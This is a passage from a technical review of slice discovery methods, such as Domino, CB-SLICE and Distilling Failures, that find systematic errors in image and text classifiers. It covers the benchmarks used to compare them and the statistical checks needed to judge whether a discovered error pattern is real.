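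Each candidate caption named one of the five subclasses, such as "a photo of a beaver" or "a photo of a dolphin". The rare subclass had the most negative score in 16 of the 20 broad classes (80%) and was among the two most negative in 19 (95%). Random guessing would have achieved 20% and 40%, respectively.

The test was easier than a real search because the correct answer was always one of five captions, and because the team had removed the subclasses on which an earlier classifier, trained on the full data, did worst. Those subclasses were probably hard for reasons besides their rarity.

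### Light image noise

Jain and colleagues also created a weakness unrelated to the subject of the photo by adding light random noise to 10% of the ImageNet training images and half of the validation and test images. The classifier was right about 48.9% of the test images overall and 43.0% of the noisy ones. Despite this modest difference in accuracy, the SVMs ranked noisy images as hard more reliably than the classifier's confidence did. Some of the images they ranked hardest had no noise but showed the object in a strange position.

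### Patterns that nobody planted

On ordinary datasets, the method produced some plausible and quite specific descriptions. On CIFAR-10, the hard images included black dogs and white cats on grass, while brown cats and white or brown dogs indoors were easy. These results come from a deliberately weakened classifier, but a stronger one, trained on 80% of the data, showed similar patterns.

In a blog post about the method, Jain and colleagues also report that an ImageNet classifier struggled with red wolves in their white winter coats, and that it recognised a fish called a tench more easily when a person was in the photo. The caption for easy tench was "a photo of an orange fish with a person", and for hard tench it was "a photo of a close-up fish". The classifier may have learned to treat an angler as evidence of a tench.

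Neither dataset has subgroup labels for such details, so Distilling Failures could not directly measure accuracy on, say, white cats on grass. Instead, it measured accuracy on the test images whose CLIP embeddings were closest to each caption's. Averaged over classes, accuracy was lower near the hard captions than near the easy ones on both datasets. This supports the captions as a whole, but an average over 1,000 ImageNet classes is weak evidence for any particular caption.

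Distilling Failures derived its ImageNet captions from the mistakes of one network, ResNet18, but the captions separated easy from hard images almost as well for a larger network and for one with a different design. The weaknesses therefore seem to come largely from the images and the training data rather than from the quirks of a single network.

#### Chest X-rays

The medical test used ChestX-ray14, the dataset in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found the chest-drain problem. Jain and colleagues examined a classifier for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among the X-rays without effusion, the ones the SVM ranked hardest looked blurrier and darker than the rest.

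This led the team to check how the images had been taken. In an AP view, the X-rays pass through the patient from front to back, and in a PA view from back to front. PA images are usually clearer, but the patient has to be well enough to stand. AP images were much more common among the mistakes and the flagged images than in the class as a whole:

| X-rays without effusion | Share that are AP views |
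|---|---|
| All | 38.2% |
| Those the classifier got wrong | 55.4% |
| Those the SVM flagged | 59.8% |

The classifier wrongly reported effusion in 12.6% of the X-rays without it. Combined with the shares in the table, this gives error rates of about 18% for the AP images and 9% for the PA images. The classifier may have learned to treat an AP view as a sign of illness, since sicker patients are more likely to need one. Consistent with this, AP images tended to be easy for the classifier when the patient did have effusion. The explanation doesn't extend to lung masses, because AP images of patients who had them were hard for the classifier.

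The SVM flagged 28.1% of the images without effusion, more than twice as many as the classifier got wrong, so the classifier must have got at least 55% of the flagged images right. The flagged images also contained only slightly more AP views than the mistakes did, so a developer who thought of comparing the two views would have found the problem without an SVM. The SVM helped by putting the most typical hard images first, and a person noticed what they shared by looking at them rather than from a caption.

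### One direction per class

Distilling Failures finds only one direction per class, however many weaknesses the classifier has. Suppose white cats and cats on grass are equally hard to classify, and the two features correspond to perpendicular directions in the embedding. The best single direction lies halfway between them. A caption that adds only "white" or only "on grass" then scores −0.71, while one that adds both can reach −1. The top caption would be "a white cat on grass" even if the dataset had few such cats. A developer cannot tell from this caption whether it describes one weakness or two. If one weakness is much more common than the other, the direction lies closer to it and may miss the rarer one.

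Two error patterns can cancel out. Suppose white cats on grass and black cats indoors are hard, but black cats on grass and white cats indoors are easy. With equal numbers of each, neither colour nor location alone predicts a mistake, and no flat boundary separates the hard cats from the easy ones. The SVM's best solution sets all the weights to zero, so there is no direction to caption. A low cross-validation score therefore doesn't rule out a pattern in the errors, because the pattern may not be linear.

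Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, tested the limit on data with several known error slices per class. Their measure was precision-at-10, averaged over the known slices. In Waterbirds and CelebA, no class has more than one error slice. In NICO++, a dataset of objects and animals photographed in different settings, each class had five. FACTS is their own method, which first trains a classifier to rely more heavily on misleading features and then groups the images:

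| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling Failures | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Domino | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.24–0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.56–0.62 |

Distilling Failures scored 0.19, close to the maximum for a method that returns one list of ten images per class. If all ten images belong to the same slice, the precision is 1 for that slice and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.2. Two images from each slice give the same average. The low score therefore mostly reflects the single list. Domino can return several slices per class, but it scored only slightly above 0.2.

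Real classifiers may well have several weaknesses per class. Rezaei and colleagues automatically tagged images with words such as "snow" or "night" and searched for combinations of tags on which a classifier did badly. Each combination had to cover at least 30 images, with accuracy at least 30 percentage points below the class average. They found 132 such combinations in a dataset with 17 classes of animals, or nearly eight per class. There are fewer distinct weaknesses than this because many combinations overlap. For wolves, "den", "den + hide" and "den + lay" count as three.

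Even a known error slice may contain several patterns. In Konforti and colleagues' example, blond men in CelebA may include distinct underrepresented groups, such as young men and men with rosy cheeks. A direction that ranks blond men as hard would not show whether the classifier fails on these groups for different reasons.

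## How often do the methods recover error slices that are already known?

Slice discovery methods are hard to score on an ordinary dataset because nobody has a complete list of the error slices they should find. Researchers therefore test them on classifiers with known weaknesses, many of which the researchers create themselves. They withhold the subgroup labels from the method, then use those labels to check its results.

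### Domino's benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 settings for Domino. Each setting has a dataset, a classifier trained on it, and labels for at least one slice on which the classifier does badly. The datasets contain photos from CelebA and ImageNet, chest X-rays from the hospital collection MIMIC-CXR, and 12-second brain-wave (EEG) recordings used to detect seizures.

| Data | Rare subgroup | Misleading correlation | Label errors | Total |
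|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

To plant a rare slice, the team cut a subgroup to 1–10% of its class. For a correlation slice, they selected examples so that the class label and another attribute had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8. The slice consists of the examples where the two disagree, such as people with glasses but no necktie. For the third type, they mislabeled 1–30% of a subgroup. They kept a setting only if the trained classifier's accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower on the slice.

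A trained classifier may also have weaknesses that nobody planted. If a car detector fails on racecars, as intended, but also on cars at night, a method that finds the night photos gets no credit. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added 1,603 settings with the simulated classifiers they also used to compare embeddings. On photos, these classifiers were right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it. Their errors outside the slice are random, so a method that misses the slice has probably found nothing real. But the 35-point gap is wide, and the team expects smaller gaps in trained classifiers. Methods often scored higher with simulated classifiers than with trained ones.

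### What precision-at-10 measures

Each method learns its slices from a validation set. The benchmark then computes precision-at-10 for each slice on a test set and keeps only the best score.

Suppose the known slice is racecars, and a method returns five slices whose ten top-ranked images contain 1, 0, 7, 2 and 0 racecars. The method's precision-at-10 is 0.7, the score of its third slice. The other four slices could be meaningless, and a developer without subgroup labels would have to work out which of the five to examine.

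Scoring a method only by its best-matching slice favours methods that return more slices. If racecars make up 5% of the test images, a random list of ten images scores 0.05 on average. The best of five random lists scores about 0.13, and the best of 25 about 0.22.

### Domino's results

Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino identified 36% of the slices in the 1,235 settings, while earlier methods succeeded in "no more than 23%" of settings. They give Domino's improvement as 12 percentage points, although 36 minus 23 is 13. Rounding could explain the difference, since rates of 35.6% and 23.4%, for example, round to 36% and 23% but differ by 12.2 points. A success means that precision exceeded some threshold, but the team doesn't give the threshold alongside these percentages, so it is unclear how many of the ten examples had to match.

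Domino therefore missed almost two-thirds of the known slices. The overall rate mostly reflects results on photos, which make up 80% of the settings, and on misleading correlations, which make up 57%. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security, because a classifier may still have weaknesses the tool missed.

They also compared the grouping algorithms alone by giving each one the same cross-modal embeddings. On rare and mislabelled slices in photos, Domino's mixture model had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639. This was 105% higher than the next-best method, George, which implies a score of about 0.31 for George. Sohoni and colleagues usually ran George with the classifier's own features, which this comparison does not test.

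On correlation slices in photos, a much simpler baseline beat Domino. It sorts the examples by their cell in the confusion matrix, so all the false alarms form one slice and all the misses another. Suppose a necktie detector is run on photos of 1,000 people without a tie, 100 of whom wear glasses. It wrongly detects a tie on 50 of the people with glasses and 9 of the others. Glasses-wearers make up 50 of the 59 false alarms, so ten random false alarms would score about 0.85.

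The baseline works less well when the gap is smaller. If the detector made 20 mistakes on people with glasses and 45 on the others, glasses-wearers would be only 31% of the false alarms. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when a correlation is strong. A developer can try this before running anything more complicated, though someone still has to notice the glasses.

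Planted slices may not resemble natural ones. Every slice in the benchmark matches an existing label, so the benchmark cannot include patterns nobody had thought to label. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) introduced SpotCheck, a set of simple artificial images in which researchers control every feature and know all of the classifier's planted weaknesses. In these tests, classifiers with only one planted weakness were easier to diagnose, so evaluations limited to them may misrepresent how well the methods work in realistic cases.

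### CB-SLICE and errors in concepts

Konforti and colleagues compared George and Domino with CB-SLICE, their own method for concept bottleneck models. These models predict the class from concepts alone, so anyone can switch a concept such as "medium size" on or off and see how the prediction changes.

CB-SLICE uses only the validation examples that the model got wrong. It has three steps:

1. Score each concept by how much switching it would change the predictions, and keep the ten highest-scoring concepts for each class.
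2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the model's scores for those concepts. Two extra terms in the loss encourage the members of a slice to share both their true concepts and their predicted ones.
3. Switch concepts again, this time measuring how much each switch changes an example's membership of its slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's keywords.

The score in step 1 for concept $i$ is

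$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat y) + \hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat y)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the model's estimated probability that the concept is present, and $\hat y$ is its list of class probabilities. The lists $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ and $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ are the class probabilities after someone sets the concept to absent and to present, respectively. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how far one list of probabilities is from another.

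Suppose a model treats a bird as medium-sized and predicts "water-bird" with 80% probability, but would give only 20% if the bird were not medium-sized. The divergence between the two predictions is 0.83. If the model is 90% sure of the size, the concept scores $0.1 \times 0.83 = 0.08$. If it is only 60% sure, the score rises to 0.33. A concept therefore scores high when it strongly affects the prediction and the model is unsure about it.

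#### Comparison on four datasets

The test used four datasets with two known error slices each. In Waterbirds, the slices are the birds on a background unusual for their type. In MetaShift, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, so the slices are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. Konforti and colleagues coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red and made pairs of 2s rare, so the slices are the uncoloured pairs of 1s and the pairs of 2s.

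In CelebA, the task was to tell men from women, and one of the two slices was blond men. The paper describes the other as women with heavy makeup, but its accuracy table divides women by whether they wear lipstick, and the classifier was much less accurate on those without it. This mismatch makes the CelebA scores harder to interpret.

The comparison included two other methods. Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, introduced, searches the classifier's own features for a compact region with a high average loss. HiBug2 describes the data by attributes and searches for combinations of them on which accuracy is low. The table shows precision-at-10 for concept bottleneck models trained in two stages, concepts first and classes second:

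| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Domino | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| George | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

George scored between 0.17 and 0.83, and did as well as CB-SLICE on MetaShift. The known slices in MetaShift may have been easier to find because they make up about 17% of each class, compared with 5% on Waterbirds. On ordinary classifiers, where CB-SLICE does not apply, Domino scored between 0.44 and 0.75 and George between 0.33 and 0.64. Domino had the higher average on all four datasets, though on CelebA and MNIST-Sum the difference was not statistically significant.

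CB-SLICE had some advantages in this test. Because it looks only at errors, it starts from a pool in which the known slices are far more common. Konforti and colleagues think this probably explains its lead. Their accuracy figures for Waterbirds imply roughly these numbers of validation errors:

| Kind of image | Images | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Land-birds on land | 2,722 | 3 |
| Land-birds on water | 155 | 28 |
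| Water-birds on land | 44 | 23 |
| Water-birds on water | 775 | 61 |

The two known slices make up 5% of the images but 44% of the errors. Sorting the errors by class, as the confusion-matrix baseline does, would produce two groups. In one, 28 of 31 images belong to a known slice, and in the other, 23 of 84 do. Picking ten random images from each group would give a precision of about 0.59, averaged over the two. Konforti and colleagues did not test this baseline, but it would have done far better than George and not much worse than Domino.

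CB-SLICE also returned more slices, between 7 and 16 on these models, compared with between 2 and 7 for George and Domino. The team chose the number for George and Domino with the Silhouette score, which Sohoni and colleagues had found unreliable for comparing embeddings. A low number restricts Domino because it starts by dividing its slices among the combinations of label and prediction. Domino's own experiments used 25 slices.

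CB-SLICE's most important advantage was its concept labels, which included the background for Waterbirds, blond hair for CelebA and the colour red for MNIST-Sum. A developer with these labels could directly compute accuracy on water-birds in front of a forest. HiBug2 received the same labels, but George and Domino do not use them. The test therefore shows that CB-SLICE can organise errors well when someone has already labelled the relevant features, but not that it would find a feature missing from the list. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or noisy concept labels may make it less effective.

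#### Captions and the model's reasoning

To illustrate their objection to captions from an outside model such as CLIP, Konforti and colleagues use land-birds on water that the classifier mistook for water-birds. The other methods' keywords described the background, such as "beach" and "ocean". CB-SLICE's keywords showed that the classifier had also misjudged the birds' size as "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water-birds, so this mistake pushes the classifier towards the wrong class. The classifier got about 80% of the land-birds on water right, which suggests that the background alone did not cause the errors.

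In another example, the model identified every concept correctly but predicted the wrong class. Blond men without a big nose make up only about 1.5% of the men in CelebA, while blond women without a big nose make up about 22% of the women. Each concept is familiar to the model, but few of its training examples are men with this combination. The two kinds of failure may need different remedies, and a caption would not show which one had occurred.

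These explanations come from selected examples, without a score for how often they are right, and they apply only to the concept bottleneck model. On MetaShift, an ordinary classifier correctly classified about 68% of outdoor cats and 76% of indoor dogs, compared with 38% and 42% for a concept bottleneck model whose two parts were trained together. A developer who trained such a model just to diagnose an ordinary classifier could therefore overestimate the classifier's weaknesses or explain them wrongly. On MetaShift, CB-SLICE also depended on CLIP to supply the concept labels.

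#### Slices that match nothing on the list

CB-SLICE also found a group of digit pairs in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2, so it gave the sum of two 3s as 5. This was not one of the planted slices, so finding it added nothing to the precision score. George's cluster of crossed 7s was similar.

Low scores on trained classifiers may therefore underestimate what a method finds. But an unmatched slice can also be a chance collection of errors, and precision-at-10 does not distinguish these from real systematic errors. Konforti and colleagues could judge their unmatched slices only by looking at them.

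### Coherence without slice labels

Yu and colleagues designed their compactness measure, which counts nearest-neighbour links, to avoid this dependence on a list of known slices. For a slice $S$, the formula is

$$MC(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of examples in the slice, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise. Four images with eight links among them have a compactness of 2, compared with 0.25 if they have only one link. Larger slices can contain more links, so comparisons between methods have to use slices of the same size.

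Yu and colleagues tested whether compactness reflects meaning by dividing CelebA by hair colour, by gender and by both. Groups with a more specific description should be more coherent. Compactness rose with every division, but variance, a standard measure of spread, sometimes rose when it should have fallen.

They then reran several methods on 886 publicly available settings from Domino's benchmark. MCSD is their own method, and PlaneSpot comes from the SpotCheck paper. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* describes PlaneSpot as reducing the classifier's last-layer features to two numbers, then grouping examples by those numbers and the classifier's confidence.

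| Method | Precision-at-10: correlation | Rare | Label errors | Compactness: correlation | Rare | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 0.474 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 6.22 | 7.81 | 8.71 |
| Domino | 0.362 | 0.525 | 0.517 | 4.14 | 4.06 | 5.53 |
| Spotlight | 0.323 | 0.287 | 0.432 | 4.78 | 2.67 | 4.20 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.261 | 0.181 | 0.294 | 2.93 | 1.59 | 3.30 |

Compactness and precision rank the four methods identically on rare and mislabelled slices. On correlation slices, Spotlight's results are more compact than Domino's but match the known slices less well. MCSD directly maximises compactness, so it was bound to do well on that measure. Its lead in precision is better evidence for the method, since precision depends on labels that MCSD does not optimise for. Four methods are too few to establish how closely the two measures agree in general.

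Domino's precision on rare and mislabelled slices was about 0.52 in Yu and colleagues' evaluation, compared with 0.639 in the Domino paper. The settings differed, and Yu and colleagues focus on the single worst slice that a method finds, which could lower Domino's score because it is designed to return several.

A developer can compute compactness on a new dataset without subgroup labels, but it doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes. A tight group of images that the classifier gets right would also score highly, so the developer has to check accuracy separately. In a test on chest X-rays of healthy patients, for example, MCSD found a slice on which the classifier's accuracy was 63.3%, against 91.0% for healthy patients overall. All the sampled images from the slice showed the patient from the left side, which is a pattern a person can recognise and then test.

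### Tests on text

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for text classifiers built from nine datasets, covering tasks such as judging grammar, sentiment and toxicity. It includes 38 linguistic features that might explain an error, such as sentence length, negation and mentions of religion. One classifier, for example, judged sentences with badly formed superlatives, such as "a kindest answer", to be grammatical.

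One part of the benchmark asks a different question from Domino's. A method learns error slices from labelled validation data, then has to flag likely mistakes in new text without seeing the class labels. Hua and colleagues compared Domino with their own method, Edisa, which also fits a mixture model but represents each error by how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. The table shows the average share of flagged examples that three language models really got wrong:

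| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63.3% | 57.0% | 51.2% |
| Lowest confidence | 51.3% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| Domino | 50.7% | 46.7% | 37.7% |
| Random choice | 31.2% | 31.6% | 18.1% |

On average, Domino did worse than flagging the examples the classifier was least confident about. The comparison is less exact because the methods flagged different numbers of examples, and Hua and colleagues tuned both Edisa and Domino on only one dataset and one language model. Still, a developer who only wants to know which predictions to distrust may not need slice discovery.

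In a part of the benchmark closer to Domino's purpose, the team mixed misclassified sentences that shared a feature with an equal number of random sentences, then checked whether each method grouped the sentences with that feature into its error slices. Edisa's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 29.2 out of 100, and Domino's was 28.1. The two methods therefore performed about equally, and neither did very well.

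### Tests on object detectors

An object detector locates and names each object in an image. It can miss one bicycle and correctly find everything else in the same photo, so a label for the whole image doesn't show which object the detector got wrong.

In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark called GESD from the mistakes of four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects. Three experienced researchers studied mistakes on over 12,000 images, rather than planting errors, and defined 42 patterns, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person and dumpsters that look like trucks. Half the patterns are for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual objects to the patterns.

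These patterns are probably closer to what a developer would see in practice than a slice created by removing training images. But the team also replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the defined patterns. As with Domino's simulated classifiers, this keeps a method from being penalized for finding an unlisted weakness. It also removes the scattered errors that make real patterns hard to see.

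Their own method, GH-ESD, uses a language model to propose descriptions of difficult cases and a vision-language model to score how well each object fits a description. GH-ESD keeps a description if errors are more common among the objects that fit it better. On the detection patterns, its precision-at-10 was 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2. An adapted version of FACTS, which had done well on image classification, scored 0.28.

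HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of attributes, and an automated judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated 36% of them relevant to a known pattern. GH-ESD returned 102 descriptions, and the judge rated 74% of them relevant. GH-ESD's list is much shorter for a developer to read, although precision-at-10 does not take length into account. GH-ESD had also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose its descriptions, which may have biased the ratings in its favour.

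Full descriptions plausibly have an advantage for relationships between objects, because "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" can all apply to a photo without showing which object hides the other. The GESD comparison did not include George, Domino or Distilling Failures, so it provides no direct evidence about how well they would find such patterns.

### Who ran the comparisons

In nearly all of these comparisons, the team running the test had developed the method that did best overall. The other methods' rankings varied between teams. d'Eon and colleagues found that Spotlight was more consistent than George at recovering planted errors that spanned several classes, but in Konforti and colleagues' test Spotlight did worse than George on all four datasets. PlaneSpot beat earlier methods when its creators tested it on SpotCheck, but came last on precision when Yu and colleagues ran it on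 Domino's settings.

The same method can score very differently on the same dataset. Domino's precision-at-10 on Waterbirds was 1.0 in the FACTS paper, but between 0.53 and 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues' main test. Differences in the classifier, the validation data and the number of slices could all contribute.

This can happen without anyone running an unfair test, because researchers tend to choose problems that suit the method they are developing, and they know best how to adjust its settings. For example, Spotlight needs a minimum slice size, which d'Eon and colleagues recommend choosing by comparing results for several sizes by eye. A team running hundreds of tests automatically cannot do that.

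Comparisons are therefore more informative when neither method comes from the team running the test. Domino did better than Spotlight in tests by Yu and colleagues and by Konforti and colleagues, and it usually did better than George in the second. There is less evidence about Distilling Failures. It did slightly worse than Domino in the FACTS paper. It did better in its own paper's CelebA comparison, but that comparison used only two Domino slices. None of these tests ran George, Domino and Distilling Failures on the same classifiers.

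## How can a developer tell whether a discovered pattern is real?

Suppose a slice discovery method returns 20 photos of giraffes standing with zebras, and the classifier missed the giraffe in 18 of them. A developer may conclude that the classifier has trouble with giraffes near zebras. That conclusion combines three separate claims:

1. The classifier has a high error rate on these 20 photos.
2. The photos share a concept, giraffes with zebras.
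3. The classifier does worse on photos of giraffes with zebras in general.

A developer can count the errors in a slice and see what its images have in common, but that doesn't show that the classifier does worse on such images in general. Suppose the validation set has 1,000 giraffe photos, 200 of which include a zebra, and the classifier misses 15% of the giraffes whether or not there is a zebra, so it misses 30 giraffes in the photos with zebras. A method that looks for similar images with many errors could return 18 of those 30, plus two photos with zebras that the classifier got right. The slice would have a 90% error rate and an obvious theme, even though zebras make no difference to the classifier's accuracy. It would leave out the other 180 photos with zebras. The classifier got 168 of those right, which is the evidence against the pattern.

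*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the harm a false conclusion can do. A company that wrongly believes its self-driving cars fail to recognise stop signs in snow could waste money collecting snowy photos, or retrain the model and make it worse on other images.

### Groups that look bad by chance

Suppose a classifier has a 10% chance of getting any image wrong, whatever the image shows, so its errors have no pattern at all. A developer splits 4,000 images at random into 200 groups of 20. The probability that a group contains exactly $k$ errors is

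$$P(k) = \binom{20}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{20-k}$$

The groups average two errors each, but each has a 4.3% chance of having five or more, so about 9 of the 200 will. Those groups have error rates of 25% or higher, so they would all pass the ten-point margin from Domino's experiments. A slice discovery method can produce such groups even more easily than a random split, because it searches for groupings with many errors.

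If the developer picked a single slice in advance, a standard test shows how often the model would do at least as badly on a random sample of the same size. *FreaAI* (2021) uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. In its example, a model classified 230 of 300 credit records correctly (76.7%), but only 14 of the 21 records with a particular credit history (66.7%). If someone drew 21 of the 300 records at random, the model would do at least this badly on them about 19% of the time, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence of a problem.

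A pattern usually passes such a test if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) explains why this threshold is too lenient for a search. A developer who tests 100 patterns, none of them real, can expect about five to pass.

### Fresh data and multiple tests

A method that selects groups for their errors tends to select groups that had bad luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new images. If the developer collected 20 more images for each of the nine unlucky groups above, the groups would average two errors again, and probably none would have five or more. Real error slices usually still have low accuracy on new images, but the accuracy gap tends to be smaller than the one the search reported.

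Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *SubROC*, using tables about people and bank customers. They divided each dataset into four equal parts, for training the model, searching for weak subgroups, testing the findings for significance, and evaluating the results. A subgroup was a combination of up to four conditions, such as "female and married". To test a subgroup's significance, they drew 1,000 random groups with the same size and class balance from the fresh data and checked how often the model did as badly on them as on the subgroup.

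A plain search for the subgroups with the lowest AUC gave these top fives:

| Dataset | Rows | Average subgroup size | Average AUC gap | Passed on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 25 | 0.95 | 1 of 5 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 27 | 0.92 | 0 of 5 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 22 | 0.83 | 0 of 5 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 24 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 |
| Approval | 690 | 29 | 0.64 | 0 of 5 |

The subgroups with these large gaps were barely above the minimum size of 20, and many had only about one member of the rarer class. If the model ranks that one person on the wrong side of everyone else in the subgroup, the AUC is zero. Siegl and colleagues' full method favours larger and more balanced subgroups. On the Adult dataset, its top five averaged 6,492 people and an AUC gap of only 0.06, and 77 of its top 100 candidates passed the test. On the smallest dataset, none of its 41 candidates passed.

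Even with fresh data, a developer needs to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by that number. For 200 groups, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.025%, and a group of 20 images needs nine errors to pass instead of five. This prevents nearly all false alarms but also misses real problems. A group with a true error rate of 30% has a 76% chance of at least five errors in 20 images, but only an 11% chance of at least nine.

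Searching on one set of images and testing only the best candidates on another is more effective. With nine candidates, the developer corrects for nine tests instead of 200, so a slice needs only seven errors in 20 images to pass. The slice with a 30% error rate would then pass 39% of the time, or over 99% of the time with 100 fresh images.

Other corrections control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are false. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares Bonferroni with two of them. One, alpha-investing, makes use of the fact that the slices a search ranks first are more likely to be real problems. Siegl and colleagues use a false discovery rate correction that remains valid when the tests depend on one another, as they do when slices overlap.

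### A study of what people conclude from slices

Johnson and colleagues tested whether slices help people reach correct conclusions. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photos from the COCO dataset, without planting any errors. They then chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and looked for slices of photos in which the network had missed the object.

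The slices came from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that picked misclassified photos at random. The three sources each supplied four slices per object, for a combined 60. The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source had produced them. Three participants examined each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

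For each kind of object, participants first saw 40 random photos and the network's overall accuracy. For each slice, they then saw its 20 most typical photos, with the errors outlined in red. They wrote one description that fitted as many of the photos as possible, marked the photos that matched it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe.

To check a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers ranked the photos of that object by their CLIP similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, following written rules and without knowing the source of the slice. They then compared the network's accuracy on these photos with its accuracy on the 100 photos closest to a plain description of the object. A hypothesis counted as correct if the gap was at least 20 percentage points. They needed at least 15 matching photos and found them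 for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Photos matching the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Domino clearly did better than the random errors, and PlaneSpot did not differ significantly from either. Participants also found both algorithms' slices easier to describe than the random errors. But about a quarter of the hypotheses based on Domino's slices were wrong, as were half of those based on PlaneSpot's.

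A clear theme did not make a hypothesis more reliable. Across the two algorithms, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos. Participants also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three described the same group, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the slices, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%.

The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the photos for comparison. CLIP tends to rank photos highly when they show the object plainly, and the network recognised broccoli in 88% of the photos closest to "a photo of broccoli" but in only 58% of all broccoli photos. When the researchers compared each hypothesis with all photos of the object, Domino's share of correct hypotheses fell to 53%. When they looked for photos that fitted the description much better than they fitted the object's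 name alone, it rose to 89%. Domino came first and the random errors last each time, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage. The matching photos also came from the test set that the algorithms had searched, so some may have been in the slices, which would make the hypotheses look more accurate than they were.

### Why slices leave out correct predictions

Johnson and colleagues were not surprised that coherent slices could mislead. The algorithms search for groups with many errors, which favors returning the photos of a concept that the model got wrong and leaving out those it got right. A participant who sees 20 such photos can name the concept correctly but wrongly conclude that the model does poorly on it overall.

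Domino's formula uses the classifier's predictions, so a slice of missed racecars tends to leave out the ones the classifier recognised. Fresh data alone therefore isn't enough to test a Domino slice. If the developer uses the same formula to assign new images to the slice, it will again favour errors, and the error rate will be high even if the slice's concept has nothing to do with the errors. To test the concept, the developer has to choose images without using the predictions.

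CB-SLICE groups only misclassified examples, so every slice has an error rate of 100% by construction. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that some of its slices reflect noise rather than systematic errors. Their ranking is meant to place these slices lower, but it doesn't account for how many similar examples the model classified correctly. Distilling Failures can rank new images using only their embeddings, but a high cross-validation score doesn't confirm that its caption describes the right concept.

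### Gathering all the matching examples

A developer can test a pattern directly by collecting every example that matches its description, including those the model predicted correctly. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic data slicing and presents it as a complement to slice discovery, which suggests hypotheses that semantic slicing can then test.

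The SemSlicer paper gives the example of a toxicity classifier that seems to misjudge comments about Muslims. A keyword search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. SemSlicer instead turns the description into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslim?" In its most accurate automatic setup, GPT-4 answers the question for eight sample texts, and a smaller language model labels the whole dataset using those texts and answers as examples.

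Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on four text datasets with 26 known slices. Using the true slice labels, they found that the models under test were significantly less accurate on seven of the slices than overall. Using SemSlicer's labels, they found the same seven and one false alarm, even though those labels matched the true ones imperfectly (average F1 score 71.6%).

Imperfect labels can cause a false alarm. On HateCheck, a set of test comments for hate speech detectors, the detector was right about 70.6% of the comments about gay people, slightly above its overall 69.4%. But it was right about only 63.8% of the comments that SemSlicer selected for this slice, so a developer who relied on SemSlicer's labels would have reported a weakness that didn't exist.

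Labelling 6,000 comments for one slice with language models cost between \$0.26 and \$9.56, depending on the setup, compared with an estimated \$432 for human annotators. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably label more accurately.

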